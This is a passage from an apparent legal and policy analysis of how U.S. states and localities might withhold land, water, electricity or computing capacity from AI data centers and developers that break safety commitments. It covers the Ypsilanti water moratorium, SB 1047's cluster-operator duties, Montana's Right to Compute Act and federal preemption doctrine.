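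The utility's board agreed on April 22. Its 12-month pause covers water and sewer service for large and mid-size data centers, AI facilities and high-performance computing centers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers* (2026). Two of the utility's commissioners, including township supervisor Brenda Stumbo, also sit on the township board. The vote was unanimous, but Commissioner Jon Ichesco worried about the cost of litigation and saw no guarantee that the studies would be finished in time, as Meerschaert (2026) reported in *YCUA Board of Commissioners approves data center moratorium*.

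The day before, the university had sent the utility a letter threatening legal action, which 404 Media's *University Claims Withholding Water From Nuclear Weapons Data Center Is 'Unlawfully Discriminatory'* quotes. The university argued that a utility may pause service only for documented capacity limits, public health issues or real financing problems, a standard close to the Colorado rule. It called the pause pretextual because the utility had singled out data centers by name, regardless of their effect on the system, while still letting other new customers connect. The utility's director, Luther Blackburn, answered that the pause was lawful and followed industry practice.

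#### How much capacity explains

The university has given several figures for the water it needs. The letter used 200,000 gallons a day and said Blackburn had confirmed in 2025 that this was within the utility's capacity. By April 2026 the stated maximum was 500,000 gallons. *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026) gives the November figure as 650,000 gallons at full size.

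Blackburn estimated the wastewater plant's spare capacity at 4 to 5 million gallons a day. Much of the 500,000 gallons would evaporate before reaching the sewer. The utility suggested that about half would reach the sewer, but experts told Bridge Michigan that 20 to 30% was more realistic. Thor Equities has proposed another data center in the utility's territory that could use 3 million gallons a day, according to Bridge Michigan.

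| Assumption | Gallons reaching the sewer each day | Share of spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| All of the university's 500,000 gallons returns | 500,000 | 10–12.5% |
| Half returns | 250,000 | 5–6% |
| 20–30% returns | 100,000–150,000 | 2–4% |
| Half returns, with Thor Equities included | 1.75 million | 35–44% |

The last row depends heavily on the Thor estimate. The Los Angeles Times cites 1 million gallons for that project, which would lower the combined share to 15–19%.

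Capacity is therefore a poor reason to refuse the university on its own, but a better reason to study both projects before promising anything to either, especially as the utility's last wastewater plan dates from 2018. It does not explain why the pause covers only computing, since a large factory could use up the same capacity. The township that made the request also opposed the project. Its web page *Data Center Information* says officials are "using every available tool to push back", and the March resolution objected to the nuclear weapons research. This opposition probably prompted the pause, with capacity as the legal grounds.

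A court might uphold the pause anyway. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), which discusses a very similar pause by an unnamed utility authority, notes that courts often accept a weak record for a general rule but demand much more evidence for a decision about one applicant. The article also suggests that challengers argue an authority cannot have powers that the towns that created it lack. This argument could be a serious problem for the utility because Ypsilanti Township has no zoning power over the university.

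*Dateline* would not help the utility much either, even if a Michigan court followed it, because refusing water would not carry out the township's land-use plan. The township had already zoned the university's site for light industry and, according to the university, had approved an Amazon distribution center there.

#### The electrical pause and the regents' vote

In July the university's president, Domenico Grasso, said it was moving away from evaporative cooling. In a letter to Representative Debbie Dingell, Grasso (2026) wrote that a closed-loop system would "drastically reduce or eliminate" the water used each day for cooling. The university has not committed to that design, and in November it was still comparing cooling methods, including one that would use reclaimed wastewater.

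The university chose a site on Textile Road in August, and on August 18 the township board responded with a 180-day pause on major electrical infrastructure. The project needs a new substation from DTE Energy, which has to follow township ordinances even though the university does not, as the township's attorney, Doug Winters, explained in The Eastern Echo's *Ypsilanti Township issues land use moratorium impacting data centers* (2026). DTE said it was reviewing the pause and pointed to its obligation to serve everyone in the township.

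The township drafted this pause more carefully. It also covers factories and other heavy users of electricity, according to 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium on Electrical Infrastructure*, so it is harder to attack as discrimination against data centers. But it may be vulnerable to an argument that a builder in Minnesota is making against the city of Eagan's moratorium on large electrical service. The builder argues that only the state's utility commission may regulate demand for electricity.

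On November 19 the university's regents voted seven to one to go ahead, approving up to $785 million in construction costs. Township officials promised to use every legal means to stop the project (Allnutt, 2026, *'We don't want your community benefits'*). They also hope Governor-elect Jocelyn Benson will impose a statewide moratorium (CBS News, *University of Michigan Board of Regents approves controversial research computing and data center*). A bill that House Democrats introduced in June would end the university's exemption from zoning. As of early December, there was no public sign that the utility had lifted its pause or that either side had sued.

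The electrical pause will expire in mid-February and the water pause in April, well before the university plans to start building in late 2027. Unless officials extend them, the pauses will mainly have complicated the design. Funding may be a bigger obstacle. The university's project page lists a $300 million contribution from Los Alamos, but the laboratory told Giella that it had no obligation beyond a general agreement to cooperate and that its parent agency's budget plans did not include the classified part of the center.

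### Ending a water contract in Case B

In Case B, where a state can revoke a site's permit because the developer broke its safety framework, the local water utility probably could not end its contract for the same reason unless a statute allowed it to. The Colorado rule requires a utility-related reason, and a skipped safety test is not one. California's test is broader. A city's refusal only has to be reasonably related to the public welfare, and a city could argue that preventing an AI catastrophe qualifies, but SB 53 overrides new local rules on that subject. *Dateline* also concerned a new connection, and an existing customer would generally have the procedural protections of *Craft*.

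A city has more freedom where it has no duty to serve. The Colorado court distinguished Boulder from Denver, which was not a public utility in neighboring Englewood because it had supplied some water users there without trying to become the only supplier. A data center outside a city's service area may likewise have to bargain for water. The city could insist on a clause that ends the supply if the state suspends the site's permit, so that the city would not have to judge safety tests itself. But if the city were the only realistic supplier, the builder could argue that *Robinson* applied and that the clause was invalid.

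A state statute would be more reliable. It could require utilities to stop supplying water for cooling once a suspension takes effect, while leaving enough for sprinklers and toilets. A water cutoff would have the same problem with shared buildings as an electricity cutoff, and it would do little to a site with dry cooling. A state that can already restrict a site's electricity would therefore gain little by restricting its water too.

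Several western states grant water rights directly and let officials refuse a new right that would harm the public interest. Nevada denied water for the federal nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain on this ground in 2000. A court might still read "public interest" as covering only matters related to water, much as the Supreme Court read the phrase narrowly in *NAACP*. Once the state has granted a right, the owner normally loses it only by failing to use the water or by breaking the terms of the permit. To withdraw a right over a broken safety promise, a state would need a statute that let it make the promise a condition of the permit from the start.

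## Compute: what a state can withhold once the machines exist

The host of a data center decides who uses which machines, so unlike a utility, it can shut out one customer while the others in the building keep working. A state that could direct the host would have a much more precise remedy than a state that controls only land, power or water.

States own very few of these machines. To deny a developer computing capacity, or "compute", a state can close a public cluster to it, stop buying its products, or order private hosts not to serve it. An order to hosts would be by far the strongest measure, but no state appears to have issued one over a broken safety promise.

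### Public clusters and public purchasing

New York's Empire AI consortium runs computers for researchers at its member universities. Its second machine, Beta, which the state announced in 2025, has 288 Nvidia Blackwell chips. They fit in four racks and draw about half a megawatt. The hardware at New Carlisle draws roughly 2,000 times as much. At 16-bit precision and 40% efficiency, Beta would take about 11 years to perform the 10^26 operations at which California's safety law starts to apply. A machine ten times as large would still need more than a year.

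California's public cluster, CalCompute, is still a plan. SB 53 set up a consortium to design it, with a report due by January 1, 2027. The legislature would then have to pay for the machines.

Frontier developers don't train their models on public clusters, so losing access would barely affect them, though it might greatly affect a startup or a university laboratory. If CalCompute ever rents capacity cheaply to small companies, California could attach safety terms from the first day, as it could with a tax break.

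A state that stops buying a developer's products cuts the developer's revenue, not its access to compute. The state can do this fairly freely, because the dormant commerce clause usually doesn't restrict a state acting as a buyer. But a developer with billions of dollars in other sales can keep renting the same computers.

### Hosts as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers

In 2024 Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that governments regulate AI developers partly through their hosts. As *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the proposal, hosts could keep records, check whether developers keep their promises about how they use compute, and enforce regulations.

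Record-keeping is the easiest part, because a host already knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. It can use those figures to estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's code. For example, 100,000 Blackwell chips running for 30 days at 40% efficiency perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. The pattern of use also helps identify training, which keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while answering users' questions produces many small jobs whose number rises and falls during the day.

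None of this reveals whether the developer tested, say, its model's ability to help with biological weapons. A host is therefore a poor witness in Case B, where the dispute is about a safety framework, unless the framework limits the amount of compute. It is a much better witness in Case C, where the developer promised to pause training and then continued, although the developer could still claim that the chips were training a different model.

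To enforce a rule, a host can cap the number of chips a customer uses, suspend its account or refuse to renew its contract. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, saying that Parler had failed to remove violent posts. The site was offline for about five weeks until it found another host. A frontier developer would have more trouble finding a replacement, because it needs far more machines.

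The proposal works badly when the developer is its own host. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own many of the computers they train on, so a state would have to rely on the company to report and disconnect itself. Rules for hosts would weigh most heavily on developers that rent, and could give them a reason to build their own data centers.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California came close to writing part of this proposal into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have regulated "computing clusters", which it defined as networked machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second and usable for training AI. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. The definition didn't specify a numerical precision, so the threshold could be about 40,000 Blackwell chips at 16-bit precision or only about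 10,000 at 4-bit.

The cluster rules applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", initially one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator needed written procedures to:

- identify the customer, its business purpose and its source of payment;
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model, and check again before each later use on that scale;
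- record the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, and when;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request;
- be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The operator had to ask whether a customer planned to train a large model, but not whether the customer was following its safety plan. The bill also did not specify when an operator had to use the shutdown capability. Texas similarly required data centers to install emergency cutoff equipment, but it specified the emergency. California's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction after a violation. A court might have ordered a developer to stop training, but it is less clear that it could have ordered a host to disconnect a developer if the host had broken no rule.

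Operators faced small fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. The demand for records might also have needed to give companies a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand because it gave hotels no such chance, and a cloud company could have made the same argument.

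Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing mainly that it singled out large, expensive models without considering how people would use them. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. It kept the published safety plans, whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but dropped every duty on cluster operators and the requirement that developers be able to shut down their own models. New York's RAISE Act also regulates only developers. Massachusetts' S. 2630 reproduces the text California adopted, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, so it would not regulate cluster operators either.

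### What hosts and developers would argue

A host ordered to drop a developer would first invoke the Contract Clause, because losing a campus-sized customer substantially impairs its contract. Courts are more suspicious of laws that affect very few companies. In *Allied Structural Steel* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota pension law partly because of its narrow focus. Case C would be even narrower because it targets one developer.

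The state can avoid most of this problem by applying the rule only to new contracts and renewals. It may also be able to use existing contracts, because cloud companies' standard terms commonly let them suspend a customer whose use is illegal. The state could outlaw the breach and leave the cloud company to enforce its own terms. However, the largest developers negotiate their own contracts and may have had that right removed.

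#### Is training a model speech?

Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected speech, although one of them, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), gave the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. A developer would argue that it creates a speaker or a publication through training, and that cutting off its compute is like cutting off a newspaper's supply of paper. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that exempted smaller users and left one newspaper company paying about two-thirds of the total.

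The state would rely on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which New York closed a bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The Court saw no First Amendment problem because the state was punishing conduct that had nothing to do with books. Resuming a training run after promising to pause looks like that kind of conduct. The state's position is weaker if its real concern is the finished model's output, as it partly is when the state fears a model that can explain how to build a weapon. A rule about securing model weights or pausing a run would be easier to defend than one that depends on a model's answers.

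#### Pressure behind the scenes

*NRA v. Vullo* limits how far officials may go in pressing private companies to drop a customer. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association. According to the NRA, she also told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held that this conduct, if the allegations were true, was unlawful coercion, but it left officials free to criticize a group and try to persuade companies to drop it. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

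Cloud companies face the same pressure. In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, about a day after Senator Joseph Lieberman's staff asked about it. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason. If a governor called a host about a developer that had criticized the state, and hinted at trouble with a permit, a court could well find a violation of *Vullo* even though nobody had signed an order.

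A public order under a statute is easier to defend because the legislature would have defined the breach in advance, an independent judge would have found that it happened, and the host would be obeying a law instead of guessing what an official wanted. *Vullo* does not stop a state from enforcing a valid law, but the developer could still try to prove that the state was using the statute to retaliate against it for its speech.

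#### Moving the work

A developer can also move its model to another state. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is about two terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second can transfer in under three minutes. Finding tens of thousands of free chips takes much longer, so a state that hosts a developer's largest cluster could delay a training run even if it couldn't prevent one. A state with only a small share of the developer's machines could do very little.

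A state could try to regulate the companies that host the machines, even when the machines are in another state. SB 1047 didn't limit its duties for operators of computing clusters to computers located in California. Richardson and colleagues similarly suggest that a national government could reach data centers abroad through the companies that operate them. They studied 775 projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them, or 48% when weighted by investment. Washington State, where Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters, could in principle try the same with machines in Indiana. But a state has less freedom to regulate activity in another state than the United States has to regulate its companies abroad, and the commerce clause would be a serious obstacle.

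### Right-to-compute laws

Montana has made this kind of denial harder by statute. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act*, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed on April 16, 2025, requires restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The protected resources include hardware, software and algorithms. The act applies to ordinances, permits and conditions, and to state agencies, counties and cities.

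In Montana, a government that restricts computing has to show an interest "of the highest order" that less restrictive means can't achieve. Montana's act names some interests that qualify, such as stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and preventing nuisances from data centers. Lawyers call this test strict scrutiny, and NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), the technology trade group's testimony for a similar bill, uses the same term. By contrast, courts normally uphold zoning if it has any rational basis.

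The list doesn't include preventing an AI catastrophe, but it isn't exhaustive, and the act's preamble acknowledges industry leaders' concern about high risks to public health and safety. Montana could probably show that the interest is compelling. It would find it much harder to prove that disconnection is necessary, because a fine or an order to run the missing test restricts the developer less. The draft clause in Case B would help, since the state would first have tried notice, time to cure and penalties. A state that went straight to the ban in Case C would probably lose.

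Montana's act has limits. A state might argue that training in breach of a valid law is not a "lawful" purpose, though the act would protect little if courts accepted that argument too readily. The act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can create an exception. Because it protects private ownership and use, it probably doesn't require Montana to open public machines to a developer or buy the developer's products.

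Local officials say that the act is hampering their power to regulate unpopular projects, according to Vanderby (2026) in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*. Missoula County still adopted a one-year moratorium in July 2026, after a company proposed a data center of up to 29 MW at an old mill. The county's resolution cited noise, heat, and effects on air and water, according to Drew in *Montana counties take different approaches to data center regulation*. Several of these concerns are close to what the act's nuisance exception covers.

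The city of Missoula tightened its own zoning in October, and CubCloud AI sued in November. The company has 18 employees and an 850-square-foot data center, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026). It argues that the ordinance prevents it from expanding and violates the act. Its chief executive told MTPR that he accepts strict rules for much larger data centers but wants the city to treat small local ones differently (*Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*, 2026). The city's attorney replied that the act doesn't let data center companies "locate wherever they please". If the court agrees with the city, localities would keep much of their control over land even under a right-to-compute law. A ruling for CubCloud might also help much larger companies, because the act has no size threshold.

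No other state appears to have enacted the same test, although several have considered it. The R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* describes a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, as essentially identical to Montana's law. By late April 2026, the Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* listed five such proposals in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. New Hampshire legislators sent their state's main bill for further study instead of enacting it, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. An Idaho measure had earlier failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

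Supporters see these laws as protecting property and free expression. Leslie Zellers, a lawyer with the Local Solutions Support Center, argued in an article by the newsroom Prism, carried by Truthout, that the laws prevent communities from deciding which industries to accept and are nearly impossible to undo once passed.

Ohio's bill cleared a House committee on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would protect the "development" of computational resources, including AI systems, as well as their use. It would therefore cover training a model more explicitly than Montana's law does. The bill would bind cities, counties and state agencies but exempt the legislature, so legislators could still pass a law like the one in Case B, though they would need to state clearly that an agency may enforce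 it.

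## Federal preemption: when national law overrides a state refusal

No act of Congress yet governs how AI developers manage catastrophic risk. As of December 2026, federal law would therefore do little to stop a state from withholding a permit because a developer broke a safety promise, though the Federal Power Act limits what the state can do with electricity. That could change quickly. Several bills would shift at least part of AI safety regulation from the states to the federal government, and the Supreme Court has struck down state penalties that duplicate federal ones.

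### Express, field and conflict preemption

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute spells out which state laws it displaces. When Congress deregulated the airlines, for example, it expressly barred states from regulating their prices, routes and services, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes. A state rule is preempted if it falls within the wording of the statute's preemption clause.

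Field preemption occurs when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state rules. A state rule is then invalid if it regulates that subject, even if it matches the federal rule word for word.

Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state rule if a company cannot obey both, or if the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The second test gives judges much more discretion, because Congress usually has several goals.

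Land use and water are among the oldest state responsibilities, so courts generally assume that Congress did not mean to interfere with them unless it made that clear. But in 2016 the Supreme Court declined to make this assumption for a statute with a clause expressly preempting state law. If Congress writes such a clause for AI, states may not be able to rely on the assumption.

### What an executive order can do

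The Supremacy Clause names the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not presidential orders. An order can still override state law if the president issues it under a power granted by Congress or the Constitution. Otherwise, it binds only federal officials. A federal agency's regulation can also override state law if Congress authorized it.

An international court ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom officials had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. Texas's highest criminal court refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled that the memorandum did not bind the Texas court.

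President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains no provision voiding any of them. It directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and the Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. Mondaq points out that creating the task force does not displace any state law. To do that, the department has to persuade a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

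The order also asked two agencies to look for grounds for preemption in statutes they already administer. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers. In July the FTC proposed a statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC has that authority, a state that cuts off power because a developer skipped a safety test is not making a model alter truthful answers.

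The order's financial threats may be more effective. States with AI laws that the Commerce Department considers "onerous" are to lose access to part of the money in a federal broadband program. Agencies must also consider giving other grants only to states that agree not to enforce such laws. But according to Legis1, funding conditions must be unambiguous, relate to the purpose of the spending and leave the state a real option to refuse. An agency also needs a statute that allows it to add the condition.

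A letter from the White House is sometimes enough to stop a state bill. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had support in the state House but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

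### Nuclear power and the reason for a refusal

The closest precedents on siting come from nuclear power. Congress reserved radiation safety for the federal government and let states decide whether they wanted the electricity. Whether a state could legally refuse a reactor therefore depended on its reason for refusing.

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The state argued that without one, spent fuel might pile up and force reactors to close, leaving customers to pay for plants that produced nothing. In *PG&E v. State Energy Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium because the state's reason was economic. It added that a moratorium based on safety would have intruded on a field reserved for the federal government.

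The Court declined to investigate whether California's legislators had really been worried about safety. It said that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that the state could have stopped new reactors anyway by finding them too expensive.

A federal appeals court was much less trusting in *Entergy v. Shumlin* (2013). Vermont had passed a law requiring the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant to close in 2012 unless the legislature voted to keep it open. The state Senate voted 26 to 4 against the plant in 2010, a year before federal regulators renewed its license for 20 years. Legislative hearing transcripts showed members discussing safety while advisers warned them to avoid the subject, and one member proposed finding another word for safety.

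The court struck down that law and a related one on spent fuel. It did not believe the economic reasons Vermont gave, partly because the plant sold its power at wholesale and Vermont's utilities could buy elsewhere if that power became expensive. Two weeks later, the owner announced that it would close the plant anyway because the plant was losing money.

*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) made it less clear whether courts should look for hidden motives at all. A company wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit, but Virginia banned uranium mining. Federal law regulates milling uranium ore and storing the radioactive waste, but not mining on private land. The company argued that Virginia banned mining because it feared the milling and the waste, and the courts assumed for the sake of argument that this was true.

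The Supreme Court upheld the ban six to three, but no opinion had a majority. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices, thought a court should ask what a state has regulated and not why. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others agreed that mining was outside the federal field but thought Gorsuch's discussion of motive went further than the case required. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the three dissenters that a state may not use its power over one activity to regulate another that Congress has reserved.

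Another reason to be careful with these cases is that the Atomic Energy Act itself makes purpose relevant, by preserving state rules made "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". An AI statute might define which state powers it preempts without referring to purpose, and legislators' motives would then matter less.

### If Congress took AI safety and left land to the states

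If Congress reserved AI safety for the federal government but left data center siting to the states, the county's one-year pause on data centers above 50 MW (Case A) should survive. A shortage of water or power is the same kind of reason California gave in *PG&E*, and it is more believable than the one Vermont gave, because a data center uses the county's water and power.

The county would still need to be careful about what its officials said. If commissioners had spent a public meeting warning that AI might kill everyone, a builder would quote them in court. Ypsilanti Township's resolution objecting to nuclear weapons research is the sort of record a challenger would seek. The speeches would hardly matter under Gorsuch's approach, but under the approach in *Entergy* they could lead a court to strike down the pause. The county's best evidence would be a genuine study of the water supply.

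Case B would probably fail under either approach. The state's condition requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, so a court could see that the condition concerns AI safety without investigating anyone's motives. If the state dropped the condition and refused the permit because of water instead, it would have to explain why it had granted permits to other developers whose data centers use just as much. A statute of this kind would let the state refuse data centers in general, but not refuse one because its developer broke a safety promise.

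Congress already limits how local governments can refuse cell towers. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 lets them decide where towers go, but they may not refuse one because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if those emissions meet federal limits. They must put a refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence. Some courts have rejected objections about property values that were really based on a fear of radiation. A similar law for data centers could require a county to state its reasons for a refusal and bar it from citing a developer's broken safety promise.

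### Penalties on top of federal law

States sometimes try to enforce a standard by refusing to do business with companies that break it. Under a Wisconsin law, a company that had broken federal labor law in three separate cases within five years could not sell to the state for three years. In *Wisconsin v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law. Wisconsin argued that it was only choosing how to spend its own money, but admitted that it wanted to discourage violations of labor law. The Court saw no real difference between refusing to buy for that reason and imposing a fine. Congress had given the enforcement of labor law to a federal board, so a state could not add its own punishment, even for conduct that federal law already prohibited.

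*Golden State Transit v. Los Angeles* (1986), decided five weeks later, is closer to a denial of land or power because it concerned permission to operate. Los Angeles refused to renew a taxi company's franchise unless the company settled a strike by its drivers. The Court held that the city could not impose this condition because federal labor law left the company and its drivers free to bargain without that pressure.

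A state has more freedom when it is managing its own project. The Massachusetts agency responsible for cleaning up Boston Harbor required its contractors to accept a labor agreement that ruled out strikes for ten years. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Court unanimously allowed this because the agency, like a private owner, wanted its project finished on time. Wisconsin, by contrast, had punished companies for conduct unrelated to anything it was buying.

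The same distinction limits the conditions a state can attach to subsidies. California once barred employers from using state grants to campaign for or against unions. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal labor law overrode the restriction, even though the money was California's. If Congress reserved AI safety regulation for the federal government, a state could likewise be barred from attaching a safety condition to a tax break.

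#### Foreign policy

In June 1996 Massachusetts restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business with Burma, because of the military government's abuses. Three months later Congress passed its own, narrower sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Massachusetts law. Massachusetts and Congress both wanted to pressure Burma, but the state's penalties applied whatever the president decided, which weakened the president's position in negotiations.

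*Crosby* relied on an act of Congress, and a president generally can't displace state law without one. But in a 2003 case, the Court let the president's agreements with European governments alone override a California law on Holocaust-era insurance policies. If the United States and China agreed on how much compute a training run could use, and a state cut off a developer that was within the limit, the developer could cite both cases. A president's general statement that America must win an AI race would not be enough.

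#### Do Cases B and C resemble *Gould*?

Case B works much like Wisconsin's rule. The state takes something valuable away from a company that breaks a standard, to make companies obey. The state's argument is weaker than Wisconsin's in one respect, because a site permit is ordinary regulation, so it can't claim to be spending its own money.

Wisconsin was enforcing a federal law, whereas the developer in Case B has broken a framework that it wrote itself and that state law may require it to follow. As long as Congress has no AI safety law, there is no federal scheme for the penalty to duplicate, and *Gould* doesn't apply. *Gould* would not even bar a state from refusing to buy from a developer that violates SB 53, although the state would still have to respect the developer's speech and procedural rights.

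Case C, where a state forbids utilities to serve a developer that resumed training after promising to pause, is also outside *Gould* today. That would change if the developer had made its promise to a federal agency under a federal statute. The state would then be punishing a breach of federal terms, and the agency might have decided that a fine was enough or that the developer had good reason to resume. (A developer working for the Pentagon would have a separate argument based on the federal government's own immunity.)

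*Boston Harbor* would still let a state set some contract terms if Congress preempted state regulation. A state that leased public land to a campus, or rented computers there for its own agencies, could require the operator to protect the data and equipment it was paying for, but could not use the lease to control what the developer did at its other sites.

### Federal lawsuits over state AI laws

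The Justice Department has joined at least two lawsuits against state AI laws, both brought by Elon Musk's company xAI. In April 2026 xAI challenged a Colorado law that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating. The department joined two weeks later, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). It argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by encouraging another kind of discrimination, which is a constitutional claim rather than a preemption claim. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one.

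xAI is challenging a Minnesota ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images of people. The Justice Department filed in support of the company, and in August a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

Neither case concerns a data center. The department joined a dispute over one in June, but it took the state's side. The NAACP and other groups had sued xAI under the Clean Air Act for running dozens of gas turbines without a permit at a data center in Mississippi. The department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the data center was critical to the economy and the military, according to the Associated Press' *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (2026). It also argued that permits were Mississippi's responsibility and that the state had decided none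 was needed. A state that decides a permit is needed could cite that argument against the department, though the department might reply that the national interest in the data center comes first.

There is no sign so far of a federal suit against a state or county for refusing a data center land, power or water.

### What the order and the framework would leave to states

The December 2025 order called for a bill to override state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. But it said the bill should not override state laws on certain subjects, including "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". This exception could cover a zoning rule, a large-load tariff and perhaps even a duty on hosts to keep records of who uses their chips.

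The exception applies only to the proposed bill. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a data center law, or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous. The exception also protects only laws that are "otherwise lawful", so a state could not use it to defend a law against a constitutional challenge.

The White House published its AI framework for Congress on March 20, 2026. The framework would bar states from regulating AI development but preserve zoning laws and other powers that "determine the placement of AI infrastructure" (Kraus, 2026, *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*). Kraus notes that this exception seems to cover a fairly narrow group of land-use rules, and that the White House might treat other data center laws as regulation of AI development.

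That is considerably narrower than the order's wording. A county's refusal to allow a data center on a particular farm would still be safe from preemption. A state limit on how much power a running campus may draw might not be, because it does not determine where the campus goes. Case B would be at greater risk, because its condition concerns the developer's conduct rather than the location. The framework also would not protect a record-keeping duty for hosts, because it no longer includes the word "compute".

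The framework has no legal force. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) advises companies that existing state laws remain in effect unless Congress acts.

### The bills in Congress

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year halt on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The main preemption proposals since then have been narrower.

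In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) analyzes the draft's preemption clause. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills and put the rules on catastrophic risk into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains what that bill would take from the states. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released a separate draft in March that would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (Mondaq).

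| Proposal | State rules it would override | What it would leave to states |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | For three years, laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model | General laws; rules on offering and using AI after release |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | New duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting | General laws; rules for companies and people that deploy or use AI; protections for minors; the state's own purchasing and use of AI |
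| FRONTIER Act (November revision) | Rules on the same subjects that are less protective than the bill | The same, plus more protective rules |
| Blackburn's draft | Rules that conflict with the draft | Everything else |

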